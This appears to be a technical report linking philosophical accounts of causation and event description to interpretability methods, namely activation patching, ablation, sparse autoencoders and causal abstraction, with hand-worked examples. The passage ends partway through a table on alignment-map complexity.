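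An alteration, which Schaffer calls a contrast, is an alternative that did not happen. The two sides disagree about what makes an alteration relevant. Montminy and Russo hold that the complete elimination of an event is always relevant, as is anything between the event and its elimination. If an assassin puts 10 milligrams of poison in a cup of coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams and none. Anything that a social, moral, statistical or other norm calls for is also relevant. A gardener's failure to water flowers can therefore cause them to wilt, but the Queen of England's failure cannot, since nobody expected her to water them. Relevance depends partly on human interests, but not on what a particular speaker has in mind.

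Montminy and Russo do not discuss John and Fred, but their conditions imply that John's loud greeting caused Fred's reply. Silence is a relevant alteration of the greeting, and if John had said nothing, Fred would not have replied. Adding "loudly" therefore cannot make the causal claim false.

Invariantists, who hold that redescribing a cause doesn't change whether a causal claim is true, have to explain why some redescribed claims sound false. Montminy and Russo use an example from Ernest Sosa in which a gunshot kills someone. The shot was a loud noise, so a loud noise killed the victim. This is true, but it sounds odd because someone who says it seems to take for granted that the loudness mattered, when the victim would have died even if the gun had had a silencer. False presuppositions can make other true sentences sound bad too, such as "Homer does not know that the earth is flat", which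 presupposes that the earth is flat.

Schaffer had already argued against explanations of this general kind. An irrelevant truth normally sounds irrelevant, not false. People also deny the odd claims rather than just declining to assert them. Forest rangers will say that the oxygen in the air did not cause a fire, because lightning did. Adding a disclaimer, such as "but I don't mean that the lightning played no role", doesn't make the claim about oxygen any more acceptable.

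Montminy and Russo explain the denials by appealing to expansion, in which listeners fill out a sentence beyond its literal meaning. If someone says "Roger is not going to die" after Roger scrapes his knee, we understand that he won't die of the scrape. The literal sentence is false, since Roger is mortal, but the remark sounds true. Similarly, "Socrates's drinking hemlock *at noon* caused his death" suggests that he would have survived drinking it at another time. People who deny the sentence are rejecting that suggestion. Montminy and Russo think the rangers would accept that oxygen was *a* cause of the fire, even if they would not call it *the* cause.

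They attribute other apparent shifts to changes in the facts. In one of Northcott's examples, an assassin shouts "Fire!" to a partner, and the intended victim hears it, ducks and survives. If a crowd was already carrying the victim out of range, the shout doesn't seem to have caused the survival. If the partner had a clear shot, it does. The judgment changes because the situation is different, not because people describe the same situation differently. McEnroe's tension, by contrast, is a borderline cause of his serve because "significantly different" is vague, so speakers may reasonably call it a cause or not.

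Montminy and Russo also have a counterexample to Schaffer. An assassin kills someone with 5 milligrams of poison after considering 10, which would also have been fatal. Suppose we wish the victim had survived, but the only alternative we have in mind is the larger dose. On Schaffer's view, we could then truly say that putting 5 milligrams in the coffee was not a cause of the death, which nobody would say. The example is good evidence that the alternatives a speaker has in mind do not by themselves determine what caused what.

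Invariantism has its own problems. Montminy and Russo admit that their treatment of McEnroe involves complex and controversial moves. Descriptions also still matter on their view, because they show which of an event's properties a speaker presents as relevant. Saying "Hello" was relevant to Fred's reply, but saying it loudly was not. Anyone who wants to know which feature of a cause was relevant to its effect still has to choose a description.

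### Causes relative to a model

Another group of theories starts from causal models. A model represents a situation with variables, each with a range of possible values, and equations that say how some variables depend on others. To find out what would have happened, we set one variable to a new value, leave the other equations alone, and work out the consequences. Jenn McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, gives the core of the definition that these theories share. X = x is a cause of Z = z relative to a model M if and only if, in M:

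1. X = x and Z = z;
2. X = x □→ Z = z;
3. X = x′ □→ Z = z′, where x′ differs from x and z′ differs from z.

(The definition sets aside cases with backup causes.) Most theories in this group then say that something is a cause outright if at least one apt model counts it as one. There is no complete account of what makes a model apt, but everyone agrees that it must at least be accurate. McDonald breaks accuracy into three conditions:

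- The variables have a permissible interpretation. The values of each variable exclude one another and cover all the alternatives, and different variables represent distinct things.
- The values that the model takes as its starting point match the facts.
- The counterfactuals that follow from the equations are true.

These conditions have consequences for John and Fred that McDonald does not draw. Lewis's two events, saying "Hello" and saying "Hello" loudly, cannot be separate variables in one model, because John can't do the second without doing the first. If we instead use one variable with the values *silent*, *soft* and *loud*, the loud "Hello" counts as a cause of the reply, since changing it to *silent* removes the reply. If the values are only *soft* and *loud*, it does not count as a cause, because Fred replies either way. But the second model is accurate only if its two values cover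 all the alternatives, which means that John could not have kept quiet.

McDonald argues that whether a model passes such a check depends on which background facts we hold fixed. In the main example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. A model that describes the chip only as *red* or *not red* implies that if the chip were red, Alice would peck. This is true if we hold the factory's production fixed, because any red chip there would be scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any color, because Alice would ignore a crimson one. The model, the meaning of its variables and the actual situation are the same in both cases.

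McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a range of possibilities, or "modal profile". The chip's red color caused the peck given how the factory works, but not if every physically possible color is allowed. No single range is correct, but once we choose one, what causes what is not up to us. People may prefer claims that hold under common background conditions because those claims are useful in more situations.

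Schaffer accepts less relativity than this, holding that once we have chosen the variables and their possible values, only one set of equations is right, so only the range of alternatives can legitimately vary. Alice's case makes this harder to maintain, because the truth of the equation depends on which shades of red were possible, even though the values *red* and *not red* stay the same.

### What it takes for an event not to occur

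All of these accounts need a view of what would have happened in place of the cause. In *The Non-occurrence of Events*, McDonnell examines how much has to change before an event counts as not occurring. If the smallest change is enough, then in the closest world where Socrates does not drink his hemlock, he drinks slightly less of it and still dies. Drinking the hemlock would then not count as a cause of his death. Lewis noticed this problem and proposed imagining the cause "completely and cleanly excised from history".

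McDonnell distinguishes this excision standard from a change standard, on which an event fails to occur if it differs in any way. A theory could apply either standard to the cause and either to the effect. Suppose that Suzy breaks a wine bottle by throwing a heavy red ball at it:

- **Excise both.** Removing the throw would have to remove every aspect of what happened to the bottle, but the glass would still have had the same color. The throw wrongly fails the test.
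- **Change both.** Any change to the throw would have to change the breaking. A green ball would have broken the bottle in the same way, so the throw fails again.
- **Change the cause and excise the effect.** A green ball would have had to remove every aspect of the breaking, which is even less plausible.
- **Excise the cause and change the effect.** Removing the throw would have left the bottle intact. Only this combination gives the right answer.

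Taken literally, even this combination lets in too much. Every distant star has some minute gravitational influence on the bottle, and removing every feature of the throw would leave a void that disturbed everything nearby. McDonnell therefore counts only the features that are essential in the context. The cause has to lose all of them, while the effect has to lose only one:

¬P(c) □→ ¬O(e)

Here P(c) means that c occurs with at least some of its essential features, and O(e) means that e occurs with all of its own.

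McDonnell does not apply this test to John's greeting, but doing so contradicts both Lewis's judgment and the result of the earlier counterpart test. Suppose that saying "Hello" and being loud are both essential to the greeting. A soft "Hello" still has one of these features, so the greeting partly occurs. We therefore have to consider worlds where John doesn't say "Hello" at all. Fred doesn't reply in those worlds, so by this test John's loud greeting caused the reply.

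This fits McDonnell's view that irrelevant detail does not make a causal claim false. We can truly say that throwing the heavy *red* ball broke the bottle, although the color made no difference. Christian List and Peter Menzies disagree, and accept only causes described with the right amount of detail. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, they hold that the redness of a scarlet patch causes it to peck and the scarletness does not. For McDonnell, "red" is just the better way to specify the cause. Whether McDonnell's view is acceptable depends on how sure we are that the claim about John's loud greeting is false rather than badly worded.

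Causal models have the same problem. If the only possible values for Socrates's drink are hemlock and arsenic, then relative to that model, the hemlock did not cause his death. Someone has to decide to include wine, or no drink at all, among the values.

### When two descriptions give opposite verdicts

Suppose one person says that John's greeting caused Fred's reply, and another says that John's loud greeting did not. According to Lewis, both can be right because the two phrases may name different events. The claims contradict each other only if the phrases name the same event, which the wording alone does not settle.

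Schaffer can also count both claims as true, but as claims about a single greeting with two contrasts. We could find out whether the speakers really disagree by asking each to finish the sentence with "rather than". Montminy and Russo count only one claim as true. On their view, the greeting caused the reply however it is described, so the second speaker has said something false, even if what that speaker meant to convey about the loudness is correct.

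On McDonald's view, each speaker may be right relative to a different model, as long as each model is accurate for the possibilities its user leaves open. If a speaker grants that John could have kept quiet but leaves silence out of the model, the model is inaccurate and doesn't support the denial.

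## A worked calculation: one activation, two descriptions, two attributions

The question of what would have happened in place of a cause also arises in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that a site holds two numbers, h1 and h2, and that the output is the difference between them:

y = h1 − h2

On the clean input the activation is (3, 1), so y = 2. On the source input it is (1, 2), so y = −1. Replacing the whole clean activation with the source activation therefore changes y by −3. (All the numbers are invented, but y could be a logit difference.) The share of that −3 we attribute to each part of the site depends on how we divide the site.

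### From events to activations

The application of event counterparts to activations is original to this report. Here, the event is the site having the activation (3, 1) on the clean input. A description divides that activation into components, each with a value, and so determines what counts as one component staying the same.

In the neuron description, the first component is h1, which has the value 3. This component is the same in every activation where h1 is 3, such as (3, 5) or (3, −2), and different in all others. The replacement value determines which of those other activations the experiment produces.

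The second description uses the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), and writes the activation as a × (1, 0) + b × (1, 1). Only b contributes to the second entry, so b = h2 and a = h1 − h2. The first component is now a, which is 2 for (3, 1) and for any other activation whose first entry exceeds its second by 2, such as (4, 2) or (7, 5). Both descriptions use the direction (1, 0), but moving from (3, 1) to (4, 2) changes the first component only in the first description.

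### Patching and ablating each part

To patch one part, we give it its source value and keep the other part at its clean value. In terms of neurons:

- Patching h1 gives (1, 1), so y = 0, a change of −2.
- Patching h2 gives (3, 2), so y = 1, a change of −1.

In terms of the directions, the clean activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), and the source activation is −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1).

- Patching a gives −1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (0, 1), so y = −1, a change of −3.
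- Patching b gives 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (4, 2), so y = 2, a change of 0.

A researcher working with neurons would conclude that both neurons contributed, the first twice as much as the second, while one working with the directions would conclude that the first direction produced the whole effect. Both could report that they had patched (1, 0), even though one put (1, 1) into the network and the other put in (0, 1).

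Zero ablation follows the same steps, with 0 as the replacement value:

| Part set to zero | Resulting activation | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (0, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| h2 | (3, 0) | 3 | +1 |
| a | (1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| b | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Patching makes the (1, 0) component look more important under the second description (−3 against −2), but ablation makes it look more important under the first. The effect of neuron h2 also changes sign between the two methods. Patching it up to its source value of 2 lowers the output, while ablating it raises the output.

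Setting the whole site to zero changes y by −2, while ablating h1 alone changes it by −3, or 150 percent as much. Ablating h2 alone changes y by +1, which offsets part of h1's effect when both are ablated. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when the parts are orthogonal and the output is approximated as linear, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only when the rest has an opposite effect, and a larger effect is no sign that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

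### The general rule

The calculation works for any number of entries. Let the directions d₁, ..., dₙ form a description in which every activation has exactly one set of strengths. Each direction has a readout wᵢ, a vector whose dot product with an activation gives the strength of that component. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) The readouts satisfy

wᵢ · dⱼ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

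Mathematicians call such readouts dual to the directions. The neurons' readouts equal their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the readouts are (1, −1) and (0, 1), so a = h1 − h2 and b = h2.

With h as the clean activation and h′ as the source activation, patching a set S of components produces

h + Σ_{i∈S} (wᵢ · (h′ − h)) dᵢ

In words: measure how far each chosen component differs between the two inputs, then move the activation that far along the component's direction. Zero ablation is the special case h′ = 0. If the output is linear, y = c · h, the effect of patching one component is the product of two numbers:

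effect = (wᵢ · (h′ − h)) × (c · dᵢ)

In the example c is (1, −1) and h′ − h is (−2, 1).

| Component | Difference between inputs | Effect on y per unit | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| h2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| a | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h1 and a share a direction but have different readouts. h2 and b are the reverse case, since both equal the second entry of the activation but a change in one moves the activation along (0, 1) and a change in the other moves it along (1, 1). To specify a component we therefore need both its direction and its readout.

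Researchers often give only the direction because they assume that directions are perpendicular. In the formula that Feucht and colleagues use to patch a subspace, the columns of R have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so the same vector serves as both direction and readout. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses the one-dimensional version. Under this convention, naming the subspace to change also determines what stays the same, which is everything perpendicular to it. The convention is convenient but optional. It would replace a description that uses the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are not perpendicular, with a different one.

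### When two descriptions give the same patch

If S contains every component, the formula gives h + (h′ − h) = h′. Replacing the whole site therefore gives the same result in every description of this kind. The same is true of any description that translates activations into new coordinates and back without loss, which is how *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines features in general. This includes non-linear descriptions, though they allow far more freedom in choosing the parts.

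A partial patch needs more agreement. Suppose that one researcher patches some components of one description, and another patches some components of a different one. They produce the same activation for all pairs of inputs if and only if the two descriptions agree on

1. the subspace changed, meaning all combinations of the patched directions, and
2. the subspace held fixed, meaning all combinations of the directions left unpatched.

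This is because the difference h′ − h splits in only one way into a piece in the subspace the patch changes and a piece in the subspace it holds fixed. The patch adds the first piece to h and discards the second. If two descriptions share both subspaces, their patches add the same piece. Conversely, if their patches agree for every h and h′, they discard the same differences and can add the same differences, so both subspaces must match.

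The operation that keeps one piece and discards the other is called an oblique projection. *NObSP* (2026) uses such projections to break a network's function into parts, and defines each projection by two subspaces, a target and a reference. A vector in the reference subspace projects to zero even if it is not perpendicular to the target.

In the example, patching h1 and patching a both change the activation's component along (1, 0). But patching h1 holds the component along (0, 1) fixed, while patching a holds the component along (1, 1) fixed, so they produce different activations. If the source activation were (1, 1) instead of (1, 2), h2 would be the same on both inputs, and both patches would give (1, 1). Agreement on one pair of prompts, or on many pairs in which h2 doesn't change, therefore doesn't show that two descriptions are interchangeable.

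The condition also shows which redescriptions are harmless. Rescaling a direction changes its coordinate values but leaves both subspaces the same. If we patch several components as a block, we can redivide that block however we like without changing the result, and we can do the same with the components outside it.

### How far an attribution can move

The direction (1, 1) was only one possible partner for (1, 0). Take (k, 1) instead, where k is any number. The strengths are then h1 − k × h2 and h2, and the two patches change y by

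−(2 + k) and k − 1

The two effects always add up to −3. With k = 0 they are the neuron results, −2 and −1, and with k = 1 they are −3 and 0. With k = −2 the direction (1, 0) has no effect, and with k = 98 it has an effect of −100, offset by +97 from the other direction. The network, the inputs and the direction (1, 0) are the same in every case, so the effect of patching that direction has no definite size until we know what is held fixed.

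Requiring right angles narrows the range considerably. For a single pair of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the first-order effect of patching one direction lies between

½ (c · Δ − |c||Δ|) and ½ (c · Δ + |c||Δ|)

where Δ is h′ − h, c is the rate at which the output responds to each entry, and the bars stand for length. Here the limits are about −3.08 and +0.08, so no single direction can exceed the whole by much. The limits are tight because the difference between the two inputs happens to lie nearly along the line that the output reads. If the angle between the two were 60 degrees, the best direction would have 1.5 times the effect of the whole site, and at 80 degrees 3.38 times.

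Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a state that changes by (1, 0) between inputs and an output equal to the sum of its two entries. Patching along (1, 0) has an effect of 1, the same as patching the whole state. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) has an effect of 1.207. The extra effect comes from a shift of 0.354 in the second entry, which does not differ between the inputs. A researcher who searched for the most effective direction would choose this one and overstate the effect of the difference between the inputs.

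### What the output settles

A component's causal role depends on how the output responds to the activation, as well as on the describer's choice of k. Moving the activation along (1, 1) raises h1 and h2 equally, so it never affects y. When we patch a, the part held fixed lies along this direction, so holding it fixed cannot mask or add any influence on y, and the patch recovers the full −3. When we patch h1, we hold h2 fixed. Because h2 does affect y, the patch misses some of the effect.

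Under the second description, the activations that leave a unchanged are exactly those with y = 2, whereas under the neuron description, h1 can stay unchanged while y takes any value. So a is unchanged exactly when the output is unchanged, and whether this holds is a fact about the network.

But (1, 0) is not the only direction that gives this result. Suppose we pair (1, 1) with (0, 1), the direction of the second neuron. The clean activation is then −2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 1), and the source is 1 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1). Patching the (0, 1) part gives (3, 4), so y = −1, and the change is again −3. One researcher could attribute the whole effect to the direction of the first neuron and another to the direction of the second. Both components have the same readout, h1 − h2, up to sign, so the well-supported claim is that this difference carried the effect.

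In a network this small, that claim nearly restates the formula for y, and it holds only for this output. Suppose another part of the network uses the sum, z = h1 + h2, which is 4 on the clean input and 3 on the source input. Patching a gives (0, 1) and changes z by −3, although replacing the whole activation changes it by only −1. Patching b, which was irrelevant to y, gives (4, 2) and has a large effect on z, changing it by +2.

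If the activation is described with the perpendicular directions (1, −1) and (1, 1), each output depends on only one of them. Patching the first changes only y, by −3, and patching the second changes only z, by −1. A third output, such as h1 alone, would depend on both directions, because two entries allow only two independent readouts. A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from an activation with a few thousand entries, so no description of a site can give every score its own coordinate.

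### A dispute over three neurons

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses a slightly larger network to show how a patch can mislead. An input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. The third neuron, h3, carries the signal. The paper calls h1 disconnected, since the output ignores it, and h2 dormant, since it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it weren't.

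Let the clean input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0), with everything perpendicular held fixed, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected neuron, h1, raises the dormant neuron, h2, from 0 to 2.

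The invariance condition helps resolve this. The first two neurons span a plane, which we can describe by h1 and h2 or by the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Patching the plane as a block gives (5, 0, 1) and has no effect under either description. Patching its parts separately has effects of 0 and 0 for the neurons, but +4 and −4 for the directions. The plane therefore contains either two parts with no effect or two parts with strong effects that cancel, depending only on how we divide it.

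In a footnote, the paper accepts that its labels are artificial in this toy network, since a rotation lets (1, 1, 0) play the role of h3. It argues that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They connect the toy example to the "lack of preferred bases in linear algebra", and point out that a network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two different ways.

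Wu and colleagues also challenge the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that does not affect later computation and checks whether the effect remains. For h3, this leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so h3 would fail the test even though it is the one direction that everybody accepts.

That result depends on the length of the vector. When (0, 0.4, 0.2) is used as both direction and readout, the patch moves the activation only a fifth of the way, because the vector's dot product with itself is 0.2 and the general rule requires 1. Rescaled to length one, the same direction gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss. The corrected test accepts h3, but it also accepts (1, 1, 0), because the network's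 single output number depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and every candidate reduces to it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer passes on its activation through 768 outputs, so different directions can leave different remainders.

### Sparse autoencoders

The general rule doesn't apply directly to an SAE. The encoder has a cutoff at zero, so a strength is no longer a simple dot product. There are also more features than entries, so an activation has no unique set of strengths. The formula must also include the error.

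Suppose that an SAE has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and encodes the two original activations as follows:

| Input | Strengths of (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (3, 1) | 1.9, 0, 1 | (2.9, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Source, (1, 2) | 0, 0.8, 1 | (1, 1.8) | (0, 0.2) |

If we decode the clean strengths without the error, y drops from 2 to 1.9 before we have changed any feature. Researchers commonly avoid this by leaving the clean input's error in place. *MIB* does so to keep the translation reversible, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserts each SAE into a language model as the decoded features plus the error. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps the original activation and adds only the change due to the chosen feature, which amounts to the same thing. The patch becomes

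h + Σ_{i∈S} (fᵢ(h′) − fᵢ(h)) vᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength that the encoder computes and vᵢ is the feature's direction. In the example, patching the three features separately changes y by −1.9, −0.8 and 0. Patching all of them gives (1.1, 1.8) and a change of −2.7. The missing −0.3 belongs to the difference between the two errors, so even "all the features" is not the whole site. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the error as a further component that can have an effect of its own, which restores the total but leaves part of it without an interpretation.

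Dual readouts no longer exist when there are more features than entries. One alternative is to measure each feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction, but then overlapping features affect each other's measurements. For example, adding (1, 0) to the activation also raises the reading along (1, 1), scaled to length one, by 0.71. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study a linear model of this problem and derive a limit on how far the output after an intervention can differ from the output after an ideal, isolated one. The limit grows with the squared overlaps between features. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters for trained SAEs.

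### A threshold

So far we have described each component by an exact numerical value, and the counterfactual test is of little use for such descriptions. There is no closest activation in which h1 is not 3, since 2.9 is closer than 2, 2.99 is closer still, and so on. McDonnell assumes for simplicity that some closest alternatives exist, but that assumption fails here. It holds again if we describe the component by a range of values.

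Suppose the output now fires exactly when h1 exceeds 1. On the actual input, h1 is 3, so the output fires. We can truthfully describe this value as "above 2.5" or "above 1". Suppose also that we measure closeness by distance from 3.

- The closest value that is not above 2.5 is 2.5 itself. The output still fires, so its firing does not depend on h1's being above 2.5.
- The closest value that is not above 1 is 1. The output stays silent, so its firing does depend on h1's being above 1.

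"Above 2.5" plays the part of John's loud "Hello".

A patching experiment would reproduce these verdicts only with a suitable replacement value. Patching in h1 = 2 from a source input leaves the output firing. This makes the first description false but not the second, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen if h1 were no longer above 1. Zero ablation makes both descriptions false and silences the output, so a researcher who ran only that experiment could attribute the output to either one. In this respect, zero ablation is closer to Lewis's proposal to imagine the cause cleanly excised than to the closest-alternative test.

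### A chosen value instead of the closest alternative

The main difference between patching and Lewis's test is that in patching the researcher imposes the alternative value, however far it is from the actual one. The result therefore supports a claim with an explicit contrast, of the kind Schaffer thinks all causal claims contain: a's being 2 rather than −1 caused y to be 2 rather than −1. The neuron description supports another claim, which is also true and is compatible with the first: h1's being 3 rather than 1 caused y to be 2 rather than 0.

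The contrast must cover the whole activation, though, because "h1's being 1 rather than 3" doesn't specify h2. If h2 stays at 1, the activation becomes (1, 1) and y falls to 0. If h1 instead falls to 1 because b changes while a stays at 2, the activation becomes (1, −1) and y stays at 2. In a patch, the researcher determines what else changes by choosing what to hold fixed, whereas for ordinary events the closeness of possible worlds is supposed to determine this.

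A second difference is that Kaiserman uses resemblance to exclude contrived sets of counterparts, but people have no settled sense of which activations are alike. The description with k = 98 also looks contrived, but without such a sense, this restriction doesn't settle whether to exclude it. An output can provide a standard of resemblance, as y did for the direction (1, 1), but a different output may provide a different standard.

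## What has been proved about descriptions that interventions cannot tell apart

Researchers can test a description of a network's activations against a complete algorithm instead of a single output. They start from an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, then look for a description under which interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching results. A theorem from 2025 shows that if any description is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network can be matched to every algorithm that solves the same task. A match is therefore not enough on its own to reveal how a network really encodes a concept, although many had hoped it would be.

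### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory behind this approach is called causal abstraction. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, and then adds the third. To test whether a hidden neuron, L3, holds the subtotal, a researcher first works out what the algorithm predicts:

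1. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 3, 5). The subtotal is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6). The subtotal is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set the subtotal to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.

The researcher then copies the value of L3 from the network's source run into its base run. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds the subtotal. If the network and the algorithm that computes the subtotal agree in this way on all inputs, the subtotal is a causal abstraction of L3.

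This operation, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching combined with a prediction of the output. The prediction makes the test more demanding because 14 is not the right answer to either input, so a patch that only carried over the source's answer would fail.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. An algorithm is a set of variables, each with a range of values and a rule for computing it from other variables. A network fits the same definition, with neurons as its variables. To relate the two, a researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables, leaving any other neurons out, and specifies how each group's activations translate into a value of its variable. These translations together form a map τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm A is a constructive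 abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i on these groups for which the translation is defined,

τ(N under i) = A under ω(i)

where ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In words: intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network that meets this definition. The network performs a task called hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of items, it decides whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. For the first pair, two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the translation maps equal values to "same" and unequal values to "different", ignoring how much the items differ. The journal article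 by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues calls this step a value merge.

### Alignment maps and how researchers find them

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. The theory therefore lets a researcher redescribe an activation before dividing it up. An alignment map φ translates the activation at a site into the same number of new coordinates, without losing information. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

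1. Translate the base and source activations into the new coordinates.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's.
3. Translate the result back into an ordinary activation with φ⁻¹.
4. Let the rest of the network run.

When φ is linear, this is the same as patching a set of directions in the worked calculation.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns φ by gradient descent. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to give the variable, and training adjusts φ to make the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The standard version learns a rotation of the activation space. Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for algorithm variables in Llama's activations.

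The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every question correctly without interventions and still score badly, because it may compute its answers differently from the algorithm.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any one-to-one map. They proved that an algorithm is then always an abstraction of the network, as long as interventions use only values that can arise from inputs or from other such interventions. The proof makes five assumptions:

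- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, as with texts or digital images.
- The activations are input-injective: different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer is output-surjective: for each possible output, some activation in that layer makes the network produce it without a tie.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
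- The network solves the task.

An invented network with only four possible inputs shows how the proof works. It outputs 1 if two bits, a and b, differ and 0 if they are the same. The site we study has two neurons, h1 and h2. h1 already holds the answer, and the network outputs 1 if h1 is above 0.5. h2 holds a copy of a that later layers ignore. The algorithm we test stores a in a variable V and then compares V with b. This seems wrong for this site, because the network has already compared a and b by that point.

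| Input (a, b) | Activation (h1, h2) | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 4) |

The alignment map labels each input with a number and writes that number in both coordinates. The first coordinate stands for V. Patching V from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 0) gives the coordinates (4, 1), which no input produces. We can work out the algorithm's output from the labels. V is 1 in the source and b is 0 in the base, so the output is 1. We can choose which activation (4, 1) maps back to, so we pick an unused one that makes the network output 1, such as (5, 3).

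We do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs and extend the map to the rest of the plane in any one-to-one way. The network's output now matches the algorithm's under every interchange intervention, so the accuracy is 100 percent. But we worked out the algorithm's answers ourselves and wrote them into the map. The construction requires only that the network have a distinct activation for each input and be able to produce both outputs.

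The general proof applies the same idea layer by layer. Because the activations are input-injective and the inputs are countable, each input can have its own label in every coordinate. Interventions then create only countably many mixed labels, and output-surjectivity supplies the activations to assign to them. In a continuous network, if one activation produces an output without a tie, so do the uncountably many activations close enough to it, so an unused activation with the right output is always available. The spare neurons preserve information about earlier variables, and runs without interventions give the right output because the network is assumed to solve the task.

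These assumptions are idealized but plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights is input-injective with probability 1 if its numbers are exact. Rounding on real computers and functions such as ReLU can give two inputs the same activation, though the small networks in the experiments showed no such collisions. Output-surjectivity can fail in language models because their vocabularies have many more tokens than their activations have entries, so some tokens may be impossible to rank first. Earlier work that Sutter and colleagues cite suggests that this is rare in practice.

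The theorem applies only when the algorithm and the network have the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't imply that a network for addition also implements multiplication. But two researchers with incompatible accounts of the intermediate steps could each find a map that passes every interchange intervention.

### Trained maps on untrained networks

Even if a map provably exists, training may not find it, so Sutter and colleagues ran DAS with alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

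One set of experiments used the hierarchical equality task, with four items of four numbers each. The network, a three-layer MLP with 16 neurons per layer, solved the task more than 99 percent of the time. With rotations, the accuracy for algorithms that compute one or both equalities fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher could take this drop as a discovery about where the network stores the equalities. But with the non-linear maps, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

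The non-linear maps also worked on networks with random weights. The best run reached over 80 percent accuracy on the algorithm that computes both equalities, although an untrained network has learned nothing about equality. But training did not always find an accurate map. For an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the first item but the reversible networks were too small to extract it.

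The other main experiments used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm in the middle layer of models from Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size. It was lower for the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, possibly because their activations had become so uniform late in training that the relevant information was hard to extract.

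The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. When a patch comes from a different sentence, the map can still alter the activation, so the patched model can answer correctly where the model alone would be wrong.

During training, the 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The complexity of the map needed for a good match fell as training went on:

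| Alignment map | Match with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near perfect at every step, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
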